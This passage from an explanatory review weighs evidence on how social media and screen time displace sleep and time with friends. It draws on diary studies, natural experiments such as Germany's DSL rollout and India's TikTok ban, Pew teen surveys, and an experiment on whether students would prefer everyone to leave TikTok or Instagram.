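Even for heavy users, the estimate may be too high. Someone who used to read a paperback for ten minutes before sleeping, and now watches videos instead, has the screen off for less time but sleeps just as long. The researchers also identified heavy users by what they did after adopting the app. A person who lost a job that month, and started staying up late as a result, would be more likely to be counted as a heavy user.

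Heavy adopters of Netflix showed no measurable loss of sleep, which seems to contradict Reed Hastings's remark that the company competes with sleep. But people often watch Netflix on a television, and a phone log would record those hours as screen-off time.

*Short-form video platforms drive mobile overuse* finds a different pattern in a representative panel of 1,764 Americans. It compares people who adopted TikTok with people who adopted Instagram or Facebook before those apps had short videos. Short video increased total phone use by up to 17 percent and reduced the average time people stayed away from their phones by 20 percent, but the effects were significant only in the daytime.

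The two results may be compatible. If only one adopter in ten loses sleep, the average effect in a study of 1,764 people could easily be too small to detect. New Instagram users may also stay up later, and comparing them with new TikTok users would then hide the sleep loss both groups share. Still, the daytime result is a reason not to treat late-night scrolling as typical of TikTok users.

### Whether online contact replaces seeing people

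Time online could displace time with friends, or it could help friends keep in touch and arrange to meet. Wallsten's diary data weakly support displacement. For each 100 minutes online, people spent about 5 fewer minutes socializing, 2 fewer at parties and 1 fewer at cultural events. They also spent 1.3 more minutes on phone calls and 0.4 more on hobbies, and he suggests that the internet helps people find others who share a hobby.

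Early findings about the internet's effect on social life changed within a few years. Robert Kraut and colleagues gave families in Pittsburgh computers and internet access in the 1990s. *Internet Paradox* (1998) reported that people who used the internet more went on to talk less with their families and have smaller social circles. When the researchers returned to the same people for *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002), most of the harm had disappeared, possibly because more of the participants' friends and relatives had come online by then.

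The answer also depends on whether researchers compare individuals or generations. Jean Twenge, Brian Spitzberg and Keith Campbell found in *Less in-person social interaction with peers among U.S. adolescents in the 21st century* (2019) that teenagers who used more social media also tended to see their friends more. Yet teenagers as a whole saw their friends less as social media spread. Sociable people probably do more of both, which would produce the correlation among individuals even if each hour online took some time from friends. The decline across generations could have other causes. It could also reflect a loss that researchers can't detect by comparing individuals, because a teenager who gives up the apps alone still has friends who are on theirs.

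Randomized evidence tends to suggest that time online displaces time spent with other people. People who deactivated Facebook before the 2018 election reported more time with friends and family, and people who blocked the mobile internet also socialized more in person. Much of the argument that online activity supports in-person contact concerns messages between people who know each other. Watching a feed of strangers' videos takes up the same time but gives users fewer chances to arrange a meeting.

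### Broadband and sleep in Germany

A natural experiment is an event outside people's control that changes what some of them can do and leaves others as they were. *Broadband internet, digital temptations, and sleep* (Billari, Giuntella and Stella, 2018) used the layout of Germany's telephone network to estimate how broadband access affects sleep. DSL, an early form of broadband, runs over telephone wires, and its signal weakens with distance from the exchange. Engineers had laid out the network long before the internet, so some households could get DSL and others couldn't for reasons that had little to do with how well they slept.

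Billari and colleagues found that DSL access reduced how long people slept and how satisfied they were with their sleep. The effect came from people with work or family commitments. In Bocconi University's *Broadband internet causes sleep deprivation*, Billari attributes this to digital temptations that delay bedtime, which some people can't make up for by getting up later. The university put the loss at about 25 minutes a night.

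That is a very large effect. If each minute online replaced 0.12 minutes of sleep, as in Wallsten's diaries, people would have needed almost three and a half more hours online a day to lose 25 minutes. Broadband may have mainly increased use late in the evening, when people would more often have been asleep otherwise. The estimate could also be too high. It is valid only if distance from an exchange affects sleep solely through the internet, but people who live far from one may also have quieter nights or different working hours.

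The study is good evidence that an online connection can shorten sleep, but broadband brought games, films, shopping and email all at once, so their effects are hard to separate. Short sleep was associated with evening games and video among people aged 13 to 30, and with computers and smartphones among those aged 31 to 59.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in 2004 and then spread from college to college. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined the dates it reached each college with a long-running survey of students' health. They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that did not yet have it.

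Facebook's arrival at a college worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations on the researchers' index. Students also became more likely to report that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. The effect on the index is close in size to the 0.09 improvement from deactivating Facebook in 2018, though it covers all students at a college, including those who never joined.

News accounts convert the result into different percentages. Todesco (2022), in *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health*, gives increases of 9 percent in depression and 12 percent in generalized anxiety disorder. The Times of Israel's *Facebook directly linked to decline in mental health, new study says* gives 7 percent for depression and 20 percent for anxiety. The newspaper applies its figures to students with a Facebook account, but the study compared colleges and didn't identify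 which students had one.

Ranking for engagement could not have caused the harm this study found. As *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out, the service had no feed of content in those years, and students looked up one another's profiles instead. Yet the study is often used as evidence against today's feeds, and the US Surgeon General cited it in an advisory on social media and young people.

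Braghieri and colleagues found signs that the harm came from students comparing themselves unfavorably with other students. Such comparisons take little time, so the study is evidence that social media does harm but adds little to the argument about displacement.

### When TikTok disappeared

India banned TikTok in June 2020, along with dozens of other Chinese apps. Researchers in *FTC v. Meta* compared Indians' use of Meta's apps with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other places chosen to match India's usage trend before the ban. According to PPC Land's *Federal court dismisses FTC antitrust case against Meta*, time on Facebook rose by more than 60 percent relative to the control and time on Instagram roughly doubled.

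India's nationwide TikTok ban addresses an objection to experiments that remove an app from one person at a time, because friends in India lost TikTok together and could move together to another app. Comparing India with the control also accounts for the pandemic, as long as the pandemic affected phone use similarly in both.

Large percentage increases can still amount to only a few minutes. Suppose the average person lost 20 minutes of TikTok a day, while Facebook rose from 10 minutes to 16 and Instagram from 5 to 10. Meta's apps would have gained 11 minutes, and the other 9 could have gone to YouTube, sleep or anything else. The Indian result shows that people treat these apps as substitutes, but it doesn't show how much of the lost TikTok time they spent off their phones.

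The American outage of January 2025 has the same limitation and was much shorter. A federal ban took TikTok offline for roughly 14 hours. In a passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Key excerpts Meta wins bout with FTC over Instagram WhatsApp deals*, Judge Boasberg wrote that people switched to other apps and that the largest share of the freed time went to Facebook. A ProMarket article adds that advertisers moved their spending to Facebook and Instagram during the outage.

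This is a comparison of the outage with ordinary days. People who lose an app for one night have little reason to change their bedtime, and many probably opened other apps during the outage to find out what had happened. If they lost the feed permanently, they might develop other habits.

### Night-time gaming bans in South Korea and China

In November 2011, South Korea barred children under 16 from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. Older teenagers were exempt, so they served as a comparison group. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy* (Park et al., 2018) compared the two age groups using answers from about 244,000 students in annual surveys from 2011 to 2015.

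In 2012, daily internet use fell by 3.6 minutes more among the younger students than among the older ones. The difference shrank to 3.2 minutes in 2013, and by 2014 it was too small to distinguish from zero. Sleep and internet addiction did not change.

The ban is a poor test of whether gaming reduces sleep, because it barely changed what children did. It didn't cover mobile games, and some children got around it by using adults' identity numbers. If students had spent a tenth of the 3.6 minutes sleeping, they would have slept 22 seconds longer, which no survey would detect. The study is much better evidence that the policy failed to give young people more sleep. Parliament voted to repeal the law in November 2021, and Ungovr's *South Korea* records that the repeal took effect on January 1, 2022.

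China adopted a stricter limit in 2021, allowing minors to play online games for only one hour a day on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. *Screen time, test scores, and state control* summarizes a study by Zhejian Wang, who found that adolescents, especially boys, moved time from games to study and, to a lesser extent, to sleep, and that their test scores rose. China also restricted private tutoring that summer, so the gaming limit's effect on study is harder to isolate. But the contrast with South Korea suggests that a limit has to cut a good deal of screen time before sleep noticeably increases. Even then, much of the freed time may go to activities that parents and schools can demand, such as studying.

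### Australia's age limit

Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required certain platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. In July, the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, published its first evaluation, *Early days, early insights* (2026). It follows 803 children aged 10 to 15, surveyed shortly before or around the time the law took effect and again in March and April.

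| Measure | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Thought most children their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Had used it without their parents knowing | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Children reported sending messages and playing online games more often. Sleep quality, time with friends, psychological distress and general well-being did not change significantly. About two-thirds of the children said the law had had no effect on them. Before the law took effect, 44 percent had expected it to affect them badly, but 20 percent said afterwards that it had.

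Most of the children were still using social media, so the lack of change in sleep doesn't rule out that social media reduces children's sleep. Half of those who still had an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. The share using restricted platforms fell by 4.4 percentage points. If the children who made up that drop had each gained 12 minutes of sleep a night, the average for all the children would have risen by about half a minute. The survey also asked about the quality of sleep, so a small change in its length might not have appeared.

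The evaluation has no control group, and its two surveys fell at different times of year. Children reported more homework in the second survey, but the first ran from near the end of the school year into the summer holidays. The children were also a few months older in the second survey, and older children are more likely to have accounts, so the law may have reduced account ownership by more than the raw figures suggest.

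The Family Online Safety Institute's *Australia Social Media Ban* (2026), which surveyed about 2,000 children and parents in each of two rounds, appears more favorable. According to its announcement, most respondents reported benefits for children's mental health, even though half the children kept at least some accounts. But parents and children who judge a policy may credit it with improvements they expected. eSafety's questions about distress and sleep, asked before and after the ban, are less open to this problem.

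The law restricts accounts but does not stop children from watching without one. The share of children with a YouTube account fell from 33 to 23 percent, but the share who watched YouTube did not fall significantly. When a child watches without logging in, the system has less personal history to use in ranking, so some children may now have a less personalized feed but as much access as before. Comparing their hours with those of children who kept accounts could help show how personalized ranking affects viewing time, though the two groups probably differ in other ways. eSafety plans to track app use, including the time of day, on the phones of children who volunteer, which would be much better evidence than a question about sleep quality.

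### How many minutes sleep loses

Sleep is the most consistently displaced of the omitted goods. Estimates from diaries, phone logs and a randomized trial are fairly close when expressed per 100 minutes.

| Source | What the minutes measure | Sleep lost per 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Wallsten | Online leisure, compared across people | 12, including other personal care |
| Agarwal and Ananthakrishnan | Screen time that heavy users added after adopting TikTok | 16 |
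| Castelo and colleagues | Phone time removed by blocking the mobile internet | 10 |

The estimates may be similar partly by luck, since each source measures something different. But a typical loss of 10 to 16 minutes of sleep is a reasonable working figure for someone who adds 100 minutes of screen time. Sleep fills about a third of the day, so it would lose around 33 minutes if every activity shrank in proportion to its length. The smaller loss means that people partly protect their sleep. The German estimate suggests that the loss may be greater for people who can't get up later.

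The loss of time with other people is smaller and less certain, at about 5 to 8 minutes per 100 in the diaries Wallsten analyzed. People lose about as much television time as sleep, but many would miss the television less. Teenagers' loss of 30 minutes of education per 100 could be serious, but that estimate comes from correlations in diaries that are now at least 15 years old.

None of these studies varied the ranking alone. Broadband gave people the whole internet, and colleges received a social network with no feed. TikTok's ranking arrived together with short videos, autoplay and infinite scroll. The comparison between adopters of TikTok and adopters of Instagram or Facebook comes closest to isolating the ranking, because both groups gained a social app with ranked content, but it measures the combined effect of short video and everything TikTok built around it.

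Ananthakrishnan has proposed that platforms switch to chronological feeds late at night. A company could measure how much sleep users lose because of ranked feeds by making this change for a random half of its users and recording when their screens turn off.

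## Surveys: how users judge the time they spend

Researchers can use phone logs to show that heavy TikTok users lose about five minutes of sleep a night, but they have to ask users whether they think the videos were worth it. *Teens, Social Media and Mental Health* (Faverio, Anderson and Park, 2025) reports a survey that the Pew Research Center, a polling organization, ran in September and October 2024. Pew surveyed 1,391 Americans aged 13 to 17, whom it recruited through their parents, and asked that they answer in private. The parents belonged to a panel built mainly by sampling home addresses at random.

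Forty-five percent of the teenagers said they spent too much time on social media, and 49 percent said they spent about the right amount. Forty-four percent said they had cut back, though the report also describes some of these answers as attempts, so some teenagers may have tried and failed. Cutting back was only slightly more common among those who thought they spent too much time (49 percent) than among those who were satisfied (41 percent). Some of the satisfied teenagers may have felt that way because they had already cut back.

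The share of American teenagers who said they spend "too much" time on social media was 36 percent in 2022, 27 percent in 2023 and 45 percent in 2024. Those swings are too large to be sampling error, and teenagers' habits probably didn't improve and then worsen that quickly. The 2024 survey dealt largely with mental health, which may have put respondents in a more critical mood. A range of a quarter to a half is a safer estimate than any single year's figure.

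### What teenagers think they lose

Sleep was the most common complaint in 2024. Forty-five percent of respondents said social media hurt the amount of sleep they got, 40 percent said it hurt their productivity, 22 percent their grades and 19 percent their mental health. Only 7 percent said it hurt their friendships, while 30 percent said it helped their friendships. Time diaries also show a larger loss of sleep than of time with friends.

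A year later, Pew asked 1,458 teenagers about three apps separately and published the results in *Teens' Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat* (2026). The question about time reads, "Overall, would you say the amount of time you spend on TikTok is…", with the answer choices "too much", "too little" and "about right" (Pew Research Center, 2026). The table gives percentages of each app's teenage users, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

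| Answer | TikTok | Instagram | Snapchat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend too much time on it | 28 | 19 | 19 |
| Spend too little time on it | 9 | 10 | 14 |
| It hurts their sleep | 37 | 25 | 26 |
| It helps their sleep | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| It hurts their productivity | 29 | 21 | 23 |
| It helps their productivity | 17 | 15 | 13 |
| It hurts their friendships | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| It helps their friendships | 23 | 36 | 44 |
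| Their experience is mostly positive | 69 | 68 | 68 |

TikTok has the worst result for sleep, and its users are the least likely to say it helps their friendships. They use it mainly for entertainment, while 57 percent of Snapchat's teenage users message someone on the app every day. This fits the idea that scrolling competes with sleep while messaging can support a friendship. But the apps differ in many ways besides how they rank content, and so do the people who use them.

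The 28 percent for TikTok is well below the 45 percent for social media as a whole, but the two figures don't conflict. A teenager may think 40 minutes is reasonable for each of three apps and still think two hours in total is too much. Questions about one app at a time can therefore miss overuse across several apps combined.

Most of the complaints about sleep are also mild. The 37 percent who said TikTok hurt their sleep include 31 percent who said it hurt "a little" and 6 percent who said "a lot". One would expect this split if many users occasionally stay up too late and a much smaller group does so most nights.

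### Memory, blame and regret

Teenagers asked whether TikTok hurts their sleep have to remember how they slept and guess how they would have slept without it. Parents give different answers, and 44 percent of those whose teenager used TikTok thought the teenager spent too much time on it. It isn't obvious whose answers are more accurate, because parents don't see everything their children do on a phone and teenagers may defend a habit they enjoy.

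People may also repeat what they have heard about social media. In the 2024 survey, 48 percent of teenagers said it had a mostly negative effect on people their age, but only 14 percent said the same of its effect on themselves. Either many of them exaggerate the harm to others or many understate the harm to themselves. The first figure rose 16 points in two years and the second rose 5, so teenagers' opinions of social media in general have worsened faster than their accounts of how it affects them.

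None of these questions is about a particular session. Someone might open an app 20 times a day, 19 times for three minutes and once for an hour at midnight, and regret only the last visit. That person would regret 5 percent of their sessions but 51 percent of their minutes. They could truthfully tell Pew that their experience was mostly positive and that they spent too much time on the app. Asking people right after each session whether it was worth the time would separate the sessions they valued from those they regretted, and would depend less on memory. Researchers would also need to record each session's length, because counting sessions alone would make the regret look trivial.

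A regret figure also needs a comparison. The newsletter post *New data* makes this point about Pew's 19 percent figure for mental health, and suggests asking how many teenagers would say the same of school, their neighborhood or their family. Likewise, someone who regrets an hour of videos might also have regretted an hour of television.

Faverio and colleagues asked teenagers who were at least somewhat concerned about teenage mental health what harmed it most. Social media came first with 22 percent, ahead of bullying with 17 percent and pressures and expectations with 16 percent. Among concerned parents, 44 percent named social media. These answers rank causes of poor mental health, but they don't show which activities people regret spending time on.

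### Asking what it would take to leave

Economists often distrust answers given with nothing at stake. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) offered American college students money to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They also asked how much the students would value having everyone at their university leave together.

The main analysis in a 2024 version of the paper covered 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users aged 18 to 30. Each answered a series of questions about amounts up to $200, which narrowed the smallest payment they would accept to a $20 range. A computer would then draw an offer for one randomly chosen student at each university, who would receive the full offer if it was above their minimum.

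This gives people a reason to be honest. Someone who needs $50 but claims to need $80 would miss an offer of $60. If they claimed to need only $30, they might have to leave for $40.

For the question about everyone leaving, the researchers said that one randomly chosen student would decide for all the participants at the university. They would pay the others whatever they needed to deactivate, so the decision would not leave classmates worse off. Students who wanted everyone to leave then said how much money they would turn down to make that happen. The figures below are averages for people who used each app.

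| What happens for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the participant leaves | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| The participant leaves after the others have also been asked to | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| Everyone leaves, including the participant | Would give up $24 | Would give up $6 |

About nine in ten users wanted to be paid to quit TikTok or Instagram if others stayed. But 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users preferred that everyone leave, even if they weren't paid. Among people who didn't use TikTok, 83 percent would have given up money to have their classmates leave it.

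### Why people stay on an app they wish nobody used

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do, though they would prefer that it didn't exist.

For example, two students, Maya and Leo, each choose whether to use TikTok for four weeks. The table shows what each combination of choices is worth to Maya, compared with neither of them using it. The dollar amounts come from the averages above, as if Leo stood for everyone else on campus.

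| | Leo stays | Leo leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Maya stays | −$24 | +$39 |
| Maya leaves | −$79 | $0 |

The −$79 comes from two of the averages. Maya would need to be paid $55 to leave while Leo stays, so leaving alone must be $55 worse for her than both staying, which is worth −$24 to her.

Maya is better off staying whatever Leo does, by $55 if he stays and by $39 if he leaves. Leo reasons the same way, so both stay and end up at −$24, although both would prefer to be at zero. Promising each other to leave wouldn't be enough, because each would gain by going back.

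A researcher who asked only what Maya would need to leave would hear $55 and might record it as the benefit she gets from TikTok. But the $55 is the difference between a bad situation and a worse one. In general,

payment needed to leave alone = value of using the app − value of being the only one without it

where both values are measured against a world without the app. If being left out has a value of zero, the payment measures the benefit. If being left out is unpleasant, the payment overstates it, and the overstatement grows as more people join.

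This affects how to interpret the estimates of a few dollars a day that Goodman and colleagues derived from paying people to use Facebook and Instagram less. The $47 for Instagram comes to about $1.70 a day, close to their $2.10 despite different methods and participants. The two results support each other as measures of what access is worth to a user while everyone else stays on the app, but neither measures what users gain from the app's existence.

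In one cell of the table, Maya gets $63 more value from TikTok when Leo is absent than when he is there, which is odd because social apps are supposed to be better with friends on them. In a 2023 version of the paper, Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that students may enjoy being among the few on campus who know the latest trends. Another possible explanation is that the question about everyone leaving made students think about the harms of social media, while the questions about payment made them think about money.

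### How a trap differs from a self-control problem

Maya doesn't have a self-control problem, because she would still choose to stay if she planned her month carefully in advance. A personal time limit strict enough to keep her off the app would leave her worse off, at −$79 instead of −$24. Someone with a self-control problem, like many participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, would welcome such a limit even if nobody else had one. Escaping a trap like Maya's requires people to act together.

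Social pressure and poor self-control can both keep the same person on an app. Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who preferred a world without Instagram or TikTok why they still used it. Among these users, 76 percent on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok mentioned the fear of missing out. In the 2023 version of the paper, 35 percent of the TikTok group described something like addiction. Self-control may therefore matter about as much as social pressure on TikTok, which relies less on friends than Instagram does.

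Like the deactivation trials, the experiment concerned whole apps, so it can't show whether students wanted everyone to leave because of the ranking, the lost time or something else.

### How much the students' choices prove

The choice about the whole campus was more hypothetical than it looked. The researchers promised to carry it out only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, but their recruitment panel included about 7 percent of undergraduates at the sampled colleges. Participants' incentive to answer honestly depended on what they believed, however, and those asked about Instagram thought, on average, that the plan had about a 45 percent chance of happening. Those who thought it more likely were also more eager to have everyone leave. This is reassuring, although people who dislike an app may also be more optimistic about a plan to remove it.

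Many users refused to take part. Only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to provide their account names, and those who refused often cited privacy or the fear of missing out. Among Instagram users, 57 percent of those who agreed and 39 percent of those who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, or about 47 percent overall. The sample was mostly female, and the students answered during the summer break, when an app may be worth more because friends are far apart.

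Users' answers to the hypothetical question don't match their paid choices very well. Sixty percent of TikTok users wanted everyone on campus to leave the app for four weeks, but only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without it. Among Instagram users, 46 percent wanted the campus-wide break and 57 percent preferred a world without the app. A four-week break is a smaller step than abolishing an app, which could explain the TikTok figures but not the Instagram ones.

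The gap is even wider for quitting alone. In the 2023 version, 35 percent of TikTok users ranked being the only student to deactivate above both everyone deactivating and nobody deactivating. When money was involved, only 7 percent were willing to deactivate alone without being paid. People are apparently much more willing to say they would like to quit than to quit without payment.

The researchers ran the same experiment with navigation apps such as Google Maps to check whether students simply disliked technology companies. Users placed a clearly positive value on those apps even when everyone would lose them, and only 5 percent preferred a world without them. This makes it unlikely that the wording of the questions produced the earlier result. It doesn't rule out that students gave socially approved answers, because criticizing Instagram is more fashionable than criticizing a map.

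Some customers of products other than social media also wish those products did not exist. In a separate survey of American consumers, 44 percent of people who had bought luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex for themselves said they would prefer a world without such brands. That share is between those for TikTok users (33 percent) and Instagram users (57 percent), though the samples were different.

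### What users say they gain

The same experiment also provides some evidence against the trap. Forty percent of TikTok users and 54 percent of Instagram users would accept everyone leaving only if they were paid. The average valuation for Instagram was only $6 below zero, so the evidence of a trap is much weaker for Instagram than for TikTok.

Teenagers also report many benefits. In Pew's 2024 survey, 74 percent said social media made them feel more connected to what was going on in their friends' lives, 63 percent said it gave them a place to show their creative side, and 52 percent said it made them feel they had people who would support them in hard times. The last figure was down from 67 percent in 2022, but it was still well above the 31 percent who said what they saw there made them feel excluded by friends. In the 2025 survey, 3 percent of each app's users described their experience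 as mostly negative.

The answers about friends are hard to interpret. News of a friend's life is valuable, and Maya would miss it if she were the only one to leave, but if the whole group left, they might share it some other way. Entertainment is better evidence of a real gain, because a funny video is still funny when a user's friends haven't seen it. Eighty-two percent of teenage TikTok users called entertainment a major reason for using the app, while 33 percent said the same of keeping up with friends and family.
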